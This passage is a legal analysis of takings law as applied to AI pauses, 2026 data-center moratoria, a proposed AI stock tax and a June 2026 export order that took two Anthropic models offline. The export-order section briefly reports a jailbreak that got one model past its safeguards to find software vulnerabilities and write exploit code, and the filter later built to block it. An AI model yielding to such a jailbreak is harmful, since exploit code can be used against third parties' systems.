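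An AI company would likewise have to prove what it would have earned without the pause. That is easier for a profitable data center than for a training run whose results nobody can predict. A company already short of money or electricity might be unable to prove any loss, like the three gold-mining companies whose claims failed in 1956.

### Measuring a temporary loss

The 13.1 percent in *Maritrans* was the difference between the barges' value before and after the law. For a temporary restriction, courts must choose between looking at the income lost while it lasted and looking at the value of the property over its whole life. The Federal Circuit has done both, in two disputes about the same federal housing program.

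Developers had used federally insured 40-year mortgages to build apartments for low-income tenants. They accepted limits on rent, and in return they could pay off the mortgage after 20 years and begin charging market rents. Congress restricted early repayment in 1988 and again in 1990, as many owners were approaching the 20-year mark, and restored the right in 1996.

In *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit looked at annual income. The owners were earning about 0.3 percent a year on their equity, when safe bonds would have paid about 8.5 percent. The court found a taking, with a loss of about 96 percent. In 2007, a later panel sent related claims back to the trial court and required it to consider the property as a whole, including its value after the restrictions ended. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), which concerned apartments in the New Orleans area,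 the restrictions had lasted about five years and reduced the whole property's value by about 18 percent. The Federal Circuit found no taking.

Both methods can be arithmetically correct. Suppose a building would earn $1 million a year indefinitely, and a restriction cuts that to $40,000 a year for five years. The owner loses 96 percent of the building's income during those years, but at an interest rate of 5 percent, the lost income is worth only about 21 percent of the building's value when the restriction begins.

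The whole-property method is easier to reconcile with *Tahoe-Sierra*, since the annual method would make nearly every complete shutdown look like a total loss. But under the whole-property method, an owner of long-lived property can lose almost all income from it for years and still appear to have suffered only a modest loss, so owners have little chance of compensation for any temporary restriction on a building.

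A restriction of a given length takes a larger share of the value of equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly than of a building's value. If a machine would earn $1 million a year for only five years, a one-year restriction that took 96 percent of the first year's income would reduce its value by about 21 percent, the same proportion that the building lost under a five-year restriction. *CCA Associates* would therefore help the government less in a case about AI chips than in one about apartments, although 21 percent would still be a small loss by the standards of *Penn Central*.

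When a suspension is short, owners may do better to challenge its legality than to sue for compensation. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that already had its permits and was about 80 percent complete. A federal judge let construction resume a month later. In December the department suspended five offshore wind projects, including Revolution Wind, and by early February 2026 judges had allowed work on all five to restart. None of these rulings concerned compensation. A similar challenge by AI developers would be harder if Congress had clearly authorized the pause.

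## Pewee Coal and Horne: when the government takes control of property

During the Second World War, the federal government shut down gold mines, and it took over most of the country's coal mines and kept them running. It owed the gold companies nothing, but the Supreme Court made it pay Pewee Coal. The seizure of the coal mines was a per se taking because the government had taken control of them, whereas it had only closed the gold mines.

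### The coal mines

On May 1, 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt tried to prevent a national miners' strike by ordering the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of any coal mine where a strike had begun or seemed likely. The secretary seized most of the nation's mines the same day. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October 12. Mine officials had to agree to run the mines as agents of the government, fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!"

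Pewee sued for its whole operating loss of $36,128.96 in those months. The Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, the part the court attributed to government operation, mainly higher wages that followed a War Labor Board decision. Pewee accepted that figure, but the government appealed. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the award by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black refused to assume that the seizure had been a sham. He wrote that the government had gone into the mining business by taking possession, so it was entitled to any profits and had to bear the losses, even if Pewee would have lost more on its own. Only three other justices joined his opinion, so his rule about losses is weaker authority than the result.

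Justice Harlan was probably thinking of these seizures when he complained about the ceremony of planting a flag in the gold-mine case. But the seizure at Pewee was more than ceremony, because the mine's managers now worked for the government. A federal agency that left an AI company's engineers in place but decided which jobs ran on the company's chips would be in much the same position.

### The raisin reserve

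The Supreme Court applied the same principle to movable goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a 1937 law meant to stabilize farm prices, a federal committee made up largely of people in the raisin business could require growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, free of charge. It demanded 47 percent in 2002–2003 and 30 percent the next year. The committee owned these reserve raisins and could sell them to exporters or foreign governments, or give them to charity. Growers received whatever money remained after expenses, which was less than the crop had cost to produce in one of the two years and nothing in the other.

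Marvin and Laura Horne and their family grew raisins and packed other growers' crops. They refused to set aside any raisins, and when the government sent trucks to collect them, the Hornes turned the trucks away. The government then fined them $483,843.53, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

Eight justices agreed that the reserve was a physical taking. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home." Justice Scalia had warned in *Lucas* that new regulation might make personal property worthless, but Roberts confined that warning to regulation, reasoning that people still don't expect the government to carry their goods away. Computer chips therefore have the same protection against seizure as land, though courts disagree about whether the total-loss rule covers them.

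Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting alone, thought the growers' claim to leftover proceeds meant that the government had not taken everything. Roberts answered that once the government has appropriated property, anything it gives back counts only toward the compensation it owes. In *Penn Central*, by contrast, the transferable building rights had helped New York show that there was no taking.

Three of the eight justices wanted a lower court to work out whether the Hornes had lost anything on balance, since the reserve was partly meant to raise the price of the raisins that growers kept. The majority refused to reopen the question and canceled the fine and the penalty. The Hornes could refuse to comply first and litigate later because the farm statute kept their claim as packers out of the Court of Federal Claims. An AI company that defied a seizure order could not count on the same treatment.

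### What an order to stop leaves with the owner

The Hornes accepted that the government could have banned them from selling the same raisins without committing a per se taking. The government found it strange that they objected to the seizure program, which looked milder than a ban. Roberts agreed that a seizure and a limit on production might cost a grower the same amount, but he wrote that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends."

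The legal difference is who may use the property after the order. If the government only forbids a use, the owner keeps possession, can still exclude others, and can usually sell. Nobody gains a right to operate the property. In *Pewee* the government gained the right to run the mine, and in *Horne* it gained title to the raisins. A company would lose the same computing time whether it was ordered to leave 30 percent of its chips idle or to let a federal agency use that 30 percent, but only the second order would clearly be a physical taking. An idling order backed by inspectors or federal locks on the chips would be harder to classify.

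Roberts defended the distinction mainly with history. Armies on both sides of the Revolutionary War had seized horses, carts and supplies, and an early commentator thought the Takings Clause was probably a response to this. That explains why courts treat seizure most strictly, but the distinction is still hard to defend to an owner who loses just as much from a ban.

### The right to keep people out

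In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a California rule requiring farms to admit union organizers was a per se taking, even though the organizers could enter only for limited hours and the farms kept operating. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the rule let outsiders enter land from which the growers could otherwise have excluded them, rather than restricting how the growers used their own land. The limited hours could reduce the compensation owed but could not prevent a taking.

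Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the rule only regulated the right to exclude and belonged under *Penn Central*. He also worried about the many laws that let government inspectors enter private property. The majority answered by leaving three kinds of entry outside its rule:

- An isolated trespass may entitle the owner to damages, but it isn't a taking.
- Officials may enter where background principles already allow it, for instance to deal with an emergency, stop a nuisance, make an arrest or carry out a lawful search.
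- The government may require access in return for a permit, license or registration if the condition has a real connection to the effects of the licensed activity and is roughly proportional to them.

Roberts expected reasonable health and safety inspections to pass this last test easily. The organizers' access failed because it was unrelated to any benefit the growers received or any danger their farms posed to the public.

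*Horne* limits what the government can demand in exchange for a permit. The Agriculture Department had compared the raisin reserve to the law in *Monsanto*, which required pesticide companies to disclose safety data in return for a license to sell. Roberts accepted that a license to sell dangerous chemicals was a valuable benefit, but he would not treat the ordinary sale of food like raisins, which he called "a healthy snack," as one. If Congress licensed frontier training on good evidence of danger, the law would look more like pesticide regulation, and Congress could probably require safety inspections. A demand for free computing time for unrelated federal research would have a much weaker connection to the danger.

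### The federal eviction moratorium

In September 2020 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention barred landlords from evicting tenants who declared that hardship kept them from paying rent. The agency reasoned that evicted people would crowd into shared housing and spread COVID-19. Tenants still owed the rent. After several extensions, the order ended in August 2021, when the Supreme Court allowed a ruling against it to take effect.

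Landlords argued that the agency had made them house people they had a right to remove. They expressly gave up any regulatory claim. An argument that the agency had restricted the use of their buildings for a year would have fallen under *Penn Central*, and *Tahoe-Sierra* would have weighed against it. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the landlords had stated a claim for a physical taking. The majority could not see how having to admit union organizers occasionally interfered with the right to exclude if having to house tenants who paid no rent did not.

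The government relied on *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which mobile-home park owners lost a physical-taking claim against rent control because they had invited their tenants in. The Federal Circuit replied that the law in *Yee* still allowed eviction for unpaid rent, and that a landlord's original invitation did not let the government prolong the tenant's stay at no cost.

Other courts have sided with the government's reading of *Yee*. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim over a Los Angeles moratorium, and Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case* describes the conflict the justices left unresolved. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed a suit over Washington's eviction bans, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*. But *Darby* controls large claims against the United States.

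The holding in *Darby* depended on tenants staying in the buildings, so it does not make every moratorium a physical taking. An ordinary AI pause would not require a company to let anyone onto its property. An order forbidding a cloud provider from cutting off customers who had stopped paying would be closer to *Darby*, but a court would still have to decide whether a customer's software occupies a chip as a tenant occupies an apartment.

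### When the order was unlawful

The government also argued that it owed nothing because the agency had never had the power to ban evictions. The Supreme Court had called the moratorium's challengers "virtually certain" to win on the question of the agency's power, and the trial court dismissed the landlords' case on that ground. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that an agency can act unlawfully and still act for the government. The United States is responsible for an order that officials issue within the normal scope of their duties and on a good-faith reading of a statute, unless Congress has expressly forbidden the order or otherwise made clear that it did not want the taking.

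In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a federal agency rented a building except for its basement, but used the basement anyway. The owners recovered nothing for the basement because Congress had set aside a fixed sum as full payment. Congress had not indicated any such limit on payment for the eviction moratorium. It had extended the moratorium by a month and appropriated $46.55 billion in emergency rental assistance.

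Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, reading more than a century of Supreme Court cases as requiring authority from the statute itself, since only Congress can commit public money. He thought the landlords should have sought an injunction instead of waiting nearly a year and asking for damages. The majority answered that, on this view, officials could occupy property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because they had no right to be there. That answer is strong where the government has insisted that its order was lawful. Under the majority's reasoning, an AI company that successfully challenged an order's legality could still seek compensation for the time the order was in force, though it would have to prove a taking.

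The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear *Darby*, 7–3, in June 2025. The government then let its November deadline for seeking Supreme Court review pass, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025). In October 2025, a trial judge at the U.S. Court of Federal Claims applied *Darby* to the owner of one rented house in Pittsburgh in *Shaffer v. United States* (2025). The judge dismissed her separate claim that the government had illegally collected money from her, because she had not paid the government anything or covered one of its debts.

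In 2026 the two sides in *Darby* began negotiating a payment formula. Multifamily Dive reported that roughly 1,800 landlords had joined and that one of their lawyers expected a settlement of about $1 billion. Dyk had warned that the government could owe far more, citing nearly $50 billion in rental aid as a measure of the moratorium's cost. The parties were still arguing over how long the moratorium had effectively lasted, because some landlords could not get a court date for months after it ended.

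### Pricing temporary control

Black noted in *Pewee* that the usual compensation for temporary possession of a business is the reasonable value of its use, and he cited two earlier cases that explain how to calculate that value. The company had neither asked for this compensation nor proved the amount, so he considered only its operating losses.

In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the government took temporary possession of part of a warehouse that General Motors held on a long lease. The company had to clear out its stock and equipment but remained bound by the lease. The government wanted to pay a share of the long-term rent. The Supreme Court held that the right measure was the rent a short-term tenant would pay for space that the occupant had to vacate and later take back. Moving costs counted as evidence of the rent the occupant would reasonably demand, not as separate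 damages. A company whose data center the government took over for six months could use this reasoning to ask for short-term prices for computing time, which may be higher than long-term contract prices.

*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) extended compensation to the value of an established business. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years and kept most of its workers. The company had no other plant and had to stop serving its customers. When the government takes a building permanently, it ordinarily doesn't pay for the business inside, because the owner can move it. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that an owner who expects the building back can't reasonably do that, since it would make little sense to build another plant in the meantime. The government therefore had to pay for any loss in the value of the customer base, to the extent that a buyer of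 the business would have paid for it.

An AI company might make the same claim if the government took all the chips the company used to serve customers and those customers moved to a competitor. The claim would be harder to make if the company could still serve them from another data center.

### Contracts that come to nothing

A seizure also hurts people who were relying on the property but didn't own it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), which the Federal Circuit drew on in the car dealers' case, Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's output for 1918 and told the steelmaker not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia received no compensation for losing this valuable bargain.

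The Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property. But the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and had no use for Omnia's right to buy. It had only made the contract impossible to perform, which the Court called frustration rather than appropriation. Omnia's loss resembled the losses that a new tariff or embargo causes people who had planned around the old rules. The decision is hard on buyers, but a different rule could make the government pay everyone along the supply chain each time it requisitioned something.

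General Motors, a tenant, did recover compensation because its lease gave it a right to occupy the warehouse itself. The navy boat suppliers in *Armstrong* also recovered, because they had liens on the hulls that the government acquired. If the government seized chips, a startup with a lease on particular servers would therefore have a better claim than one with a contract for a certain amount of computing time, even if both had paid the same price for the same work.

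### A tax paid in company stock

Critics of a 2026 Senate proposal argued that transferring AI companies' shares would be a taking. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the bill covers companies with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year and would put the shares in a fund that pays Americans a 5 percent annual dividend. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions it considered harmful. In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp (2026) thought the bill unlikely to become law with Republicans in power.

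Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, journalism, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He reasons that humanity should share the wealth because the technology rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity." The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* also presents public ownership as a way to give ordinary people a say in the technology's future.

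Ilya Somin, a law professor, replied in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that stock is private property and that taking half of it is confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. If the label were enough, he wrote, the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. He also thought Sanders's reasoning would justify taking almost anything, since nearly all productive work relies on knowledge that other people accumulated. If companies used creative works illegally, the creators can sue, whereas a federal fund would not compensate them. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, endorsed the takings argument.

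*Horne* supports Somin. The government would acquire title and voting power, and its 50 percent share would be close to the 47 percent of the crop it demanded from raisin growers. Sanders's defenders would have to rely on the taxing power, and they could cite *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Court upheld a Maryland levy of 10 percent of oyster packers' marketable shells or the equivalent in money. But in *Horne*, Roberts distinguished *Leonard* because Maryland law made the oysters state property and the packers had accepted that the state could tax their business as a privilege. Sanders in effect treats AI as public property, like the oysters, but no comparable law makes the public the owner of the companies' models, and learning from public knowledge does not by itself create ownership.

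The Court has recently given governments more room when they seize property to collect a tax debt. A Michigan county sold a house it had appraised at $194,400 for about $76,000 to collect a disputed bill of about $2,200. The Court unanimously ruled that the owner's estate could recover only the sale price less the debt, a decision Somin (2026) criticized in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*. The ruling covered how much a government must return after collecting an ordinary tax and did not address whether it can create a debt payable only in shares.

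A tax that companies could pay in either cash or stock would be much harder to challenge as a taking, although it might face other constitutional limits on federal taxes. It would also give the commission fewer votes if companies chose to pay cash. Under Sanders's plan, the commission might be able to use its shares to block a training run without any regulation, but the government would have to pay for those shares if a court agreed with Somin.

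## The data-center construction moratoria of 2026

In 2026, cities, counties and one state temporarily stopped companies from building data centers, much as the Lake Tahoe agency had stopped people from building houses. Like most government action against AI infrastructure that year, these moratoria involved no seizure. Residents worried mostly about water, electricity and noise. Some developers sued, and a few argued that a freeze had taken their property, but courts based their early rulings on other areas of law.

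### Hill County, Texas

On May 12, 2026, the commissioners of Hill County, in rural North Texas, voted three to two to ban data-center construction in the county's unincorporated areas for up to a year. A developer sued 15 days later. According to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the county attorney had told the commissioners before the vote that they did not appear to have the legal authority to impose a ban. Shane Brassell, the county's top elected official, voted for the ban even though he said "it's illegal."

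The company had spent nearly $1 million over 16 months on a planned 1,235-megawatt data center, and it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. It put the county's potential liability at more than $100 million. Since it had spent so little, nearly all of that figure had to come from what the project might have been worth. It brought seven claims:

- Two concerned the county's authority. Texas counties have only the powers that the state constitution and statutes give them, and the company argued that none of those powers covers a construction ban.
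- Two were takings claims, one under the Fifth Amendment and one under the Texas constitution. In the federal claim, the company called the ban a per se taking or, failing that, a taking under *Penn Central*.
- Two alleged violations of due process.
- One alleged that the county had impaired the company's contracts and legislated retroactively.

The takings claims had weaknesses. The company had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for the land, most of which the local appraisal district valued at $7,100 an acre. It blamed the ban for this drop of about 93 percent. But a buyer who expected the ban to end in a year would not price the land as if nobody could ever build there. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a one-year delay reduces a project's value by about 5 percent. The land could also still be farmed, so a total loss would be hard to prove. And because the company held only contracts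 to buy the land, the county could have cited *Omnia*, the steel case, to argue that the ban had only frustrated those contracts.

The company had a better argument about timing. The operator of the Texas power grid was running a one-time process, Batch Zero, to allocate electricity to large new users. On the day the county adopted the ban, the company learned that it was eligible. To stay eligible, it had to attest by July 10 that it had every discretionary local approval it needed, or needed none, which it could not do during the ban. RCM Hill alleged that losing its place would delay the project by roughly two years. A short ban could therefore have caused a longer loss, as the temporary floods did in the Arkansas timber case. The county might have replied that a place in a queue is not property, but a court could still have counted the delay as part of the ban's economic impact.

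No court ruled on these issues. On June 4, 23 days after adopting the ban, the commissioners unanimously repealed it and replaced it with a checklist for data-center developers. Brassell told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the ban had been a success and that the checklist was on firmer legal ground. The company later dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

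The payment was a thousandth of the liability the company had cited, but it is weak evidence of what the takings claims were worth. The repeal came before the July deadline, so the company got back most of what it wanted. The repeal also limited any taking to about three weeks, for which the county could still have owed compensation under *First English*. Lawyers at K&L Gates wrote in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the challenge to the county's authority was perhaps the developer's strongest argument, and that the quick repeal appeared to support it.

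### Vested rights and Chatham County

Developers often rely first on vested rights. A project with vested rights has advanced far enough under the old rules that a local government can't apply new ones to it. States differ on when rights vest. According to Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, in some states they may vest when the developer files a complete application or when officials issue a permit. Other states require both an official approval and substantial spending in good-faith reliance on it.

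A vested-rights claim appeals to developers mainly because a company that wins one can build instead of only collecting money. The company also avoids the *Penn Central* test, so it doesn't have to show how much value its property has lost. Vorys suggests that takings claims are worth considering even when vested rights are unavailable, and that they are stronger when a government keeps extending a moratorium or applies it selectively.

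Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. Eco TIP West, the developer of a planned 750-megawatt data center, alleged in its *Complaint* (2026) that it had already spent more than $11 million. In October 2025, the county's planning director had confirmed in writing that the company could build a data center on its land "by right," meaning without special approval. The company claimed vested rights and a statutory exemption for projects already under way. It also argued that the county had skipped findings that state law requires, such as an explanation of why no alternative to a moratorium would be adequate. It sought damages for a due process violation, but its summary of claims did not include a taking.

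Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* reported that a state judge exempted the company from the moratorium. The company's evidence of written approval followed by heavy spending would also have helped with a takings claim, because it is good proof of investment-backed expectations. But proving a taking would also have required evidence of a serious economic loss, and a one-year delay might not have been enough.

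The litigation has not ended local interest in moratoria. In late October 2026, Chatham leaders and environmental activists called for a statewide moratorium (Taylor 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). Elsewhere in the state, Forsyth County rejected a moratorium after its attorney warned of possible lawsuits (Laissle 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

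### Suits in other places

Developers have used a range of arguments against local freezes:

| Place | Freeze | Money or project at stake | Main arguments | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Up to one year | Nearly $1 million spent | No county authority; taking | Repealed; suit dropped for $100,000 in fees |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | One year | More than $11 million spent | Vested rights; missing findings | Judge exempted the developer |
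| Eagan, Minnesota | One year | $50,000 in damages sought | No city authority over electricity | No reported ruling |
| Gibraltar, Michigan | Adopted March 9, 2026 | 100-megawatt project | Violation of state and local zoning law | No reported ruling |
| Imperial County, California | Emergency freeze during a study | Would be the state's largest data center | No immediate threat | Judge struck it down |
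| Nashville, Tennessee | July 21 to December 1, 2026 | $23 million land purchase | Vested rights; equal protection | Judge largely dismissed the suit |

In Eagan, the owner of a data center argues that only the state utilities commission may regulate demand for electricity, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). The city says it denied the owner a permit because the existing zoning did not allow the proposed use. If so, the owner would struggle to show that the moratorium caused its loss.

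The Gibraltar developer had applied in February, before the city council acted. *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports the developer's claim that the council adopted the freeze specifically to defeat that application. The developer also argues that the city could not amend its zoning ordinance by resolution, and that Michigan law restricts cities from banning a land use completely.

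In September 2026 a judge ruled against Imperial County's emergency moratorium because the county hadn't shown a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, which California requires before a county may adopt one. The county began drafting a replacement (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). Even after the ruling, the data-center project still needed a full environmental review before construction could begin. That would complicate any claim for compensation, since a developer who could not have built during the freeze anyway may have lost little from it. A federal agency that used emergency powers to halt AI work might need similar evidence if the statute required an immediate threat.

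The developer DC BLOX planned to build a data center next to Nashville's zoo. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the zoning administrator had ruled a data center acceptable under the zoning then in force. The company sued, claiming vested rights and, according to Techstrong IT, saying the city had treated another pending application differently. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in October 2026. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported that the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was asserting, although the judge left it free to sue again. Takings claims also depend on identifying the property, as the owner of the *Atlantic Star* found. But in 2013 a Tennessee appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Dinkins, reversed the dismissal of a developer's takings claim over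 a temporary development moratorium.

### New York's Executive Order 62

New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on new data centers. On June 4, 2026, the legislature passed a bill to halt permits for one year for data centers expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, but on July 14 she signed Executive Order 62, which pauses only discretionary environmental permits, for one year, and only for data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts. According to WilmerHale, a state agency will use the year to study effects on energy demand, water and air. The state will also write a framework for negotiations between developers and communities over matters such as local hiring and infrastructure.

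A takings claim against this order would be difficult. The order has an end date and a program of study, and it lasts no more than a year. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Court suggested that moratoria longer than a year should be viewed with special skepticism. The order also withholds permits that officials might have refused anyway, so an applicant would have trouble showing that it was entitled to one. The claim would be stronger if the state kept renewing the pause after finishing its study. The conditions that the state adopts during the pause may matter more to many developers than the pause itself.

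### S. 4214, the federal moratorium bill

Senator Sanders introduced a much broader federal ban on March 25, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed further laws. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. It would not require data centers already running to shut down. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June.

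Takings claims would probably matter more under this bill than they have in the local disputes. Congress has far more power over a national industry than a Texas county has over construction, and state rules about vested rights can't stop a federal statute. A developer could still argue that a vested right to build was property and that Congress had taken it. The bill has no compensation provision, but that omission alone would not prevent owners from suing under the Tucker Act.

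The missing end date would help them. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, Justice Stevens assumed that land would recover its value once the ban ended, but a buyer could not know when the ban under S. 4214 would end. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a one-year delay reduces a project's value by about 5 percent and a ten-year delay by about 39 percent, so both sides would have to predict how long Congress would take. The Tahoe moratoria had no fixed end date either, but the agency that imposed them was working to deadlines, whereas S. 4214 would not require anyone to draft the laws that would end the ban.

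An indefinite ban might also be easy to challenge early. In *SW Nashville EB Owner v. Metropolitan Government*, a 2026 case that did not involve a data center, a trial judge dismissed a takings claim over a hold on building permits because the city had never made a final decision. The Sixth Circuit reversed. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the owner, the hold had lasted four years and the court considered it a definitive decision. S. 4214 has no waiver procedure, so the government could not argue that an owner should have asked for an exemption first. The Hill County ban had a waiver clause, and the developer had to explain why it had not requested a waiver.

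The effect of the ban on upgrades would depend on how a court read "upgrading," which the bill also leaves undefined. If the term included replacing old chips with better ones, the ban would interfere with existing businesses, and owners have had more success with claims of that kind than with claims about future plans. A running data center would still earn money, so its owner could not plausibly allege a total loss at the start. But its chips would wear out or fall behind those in other countries, and the owner's loss would grow each year.

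Companies with half-finished buildings would be in a stronger position, because under the bill construction may not "commence or proceed." They would have spent money under the old rules and have no income from the building. They could try to sell the chips they had bought, but the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, and fewer American data centers would need chips if they couldn't upgrade.

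The conditions for ending the ban would complicate the government's defense. The bill's findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out," and a court could weigh evidence of that danger in the government's favor. But the ban would continue until new laws also ensured that workers shared in the gains from AI and that new data centers created union jobs and did not raise electricity bills. Even then, Congress would have to end it expressly. Owners could cite *Armstrong* and argue that Congress was making them bear the cost of a broad economic program. The government would cite *Penn Central* and point out that the bill applies to the whole industry. It would struggle more to explain why an owner who had met every safety concern should still have to wait for Congress to act on the economic conditions.

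## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models without a license, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Unlike the data-center moratoria, which stopped construction, this order restricted finished products. A customer sued to have the order set aside, but no one appears to have sued for compensation.

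### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

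Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States," including those employed by Anthropic. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

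The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order had been in force for 18 days, and customers had gone without Fable 5 for about 19. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised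 the government earlier access to new models and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two authorities the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets officials notify an individual company that it needs a license, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had often used such "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

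Lawyers' main doubt was whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer, while the model weights stay with the company. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to do so.

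Commerce might have replied that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce's own rules weaken this reply. Giving a foreigner in the United States the human-readable source code of a controlled program counts as an export, but giving that person the version a computer runs does not, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The letter also covered every foreign national in the world, although the regulation it cited concerns only military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries.

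Rozenshtein still thought the authority was plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the United States in federal district court in Washington on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company's developers included Canadians working from Canada, and that the company called the harm to its business "existential." Anthropic was not a party.

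Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and other federal laws, and asked the court to set the order aside. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, but the summary in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) does not mention a takings claim. *Omnia*, the steel case, would have been an obstacle to such a claim, because the government had restricted Legion's supplier and only frustrated Legion's contract. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

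### Whether the order was a taking

Anthropic has not announced a takings claim, so any analysis of one is hypothetical. A claim would probably have failed, mainly because the loss was so brief.

Anthropic's most obvious property was its model weights, which it could have called trade secrets, like the pesticide data in *Monsanto*. But the government neither obtained nor disclosed the weights. Anthropic kept them and its American staff could still work with them, so there was no physical taking. The government would have preferred to describe the property as a right to serve foreign customers. It could then have cited the case of the *Atlantic Star*, the trawler whose owner had no property right to fish in federal waters, and pointed out that the export statute was already eight years old when Anthropic released the models.

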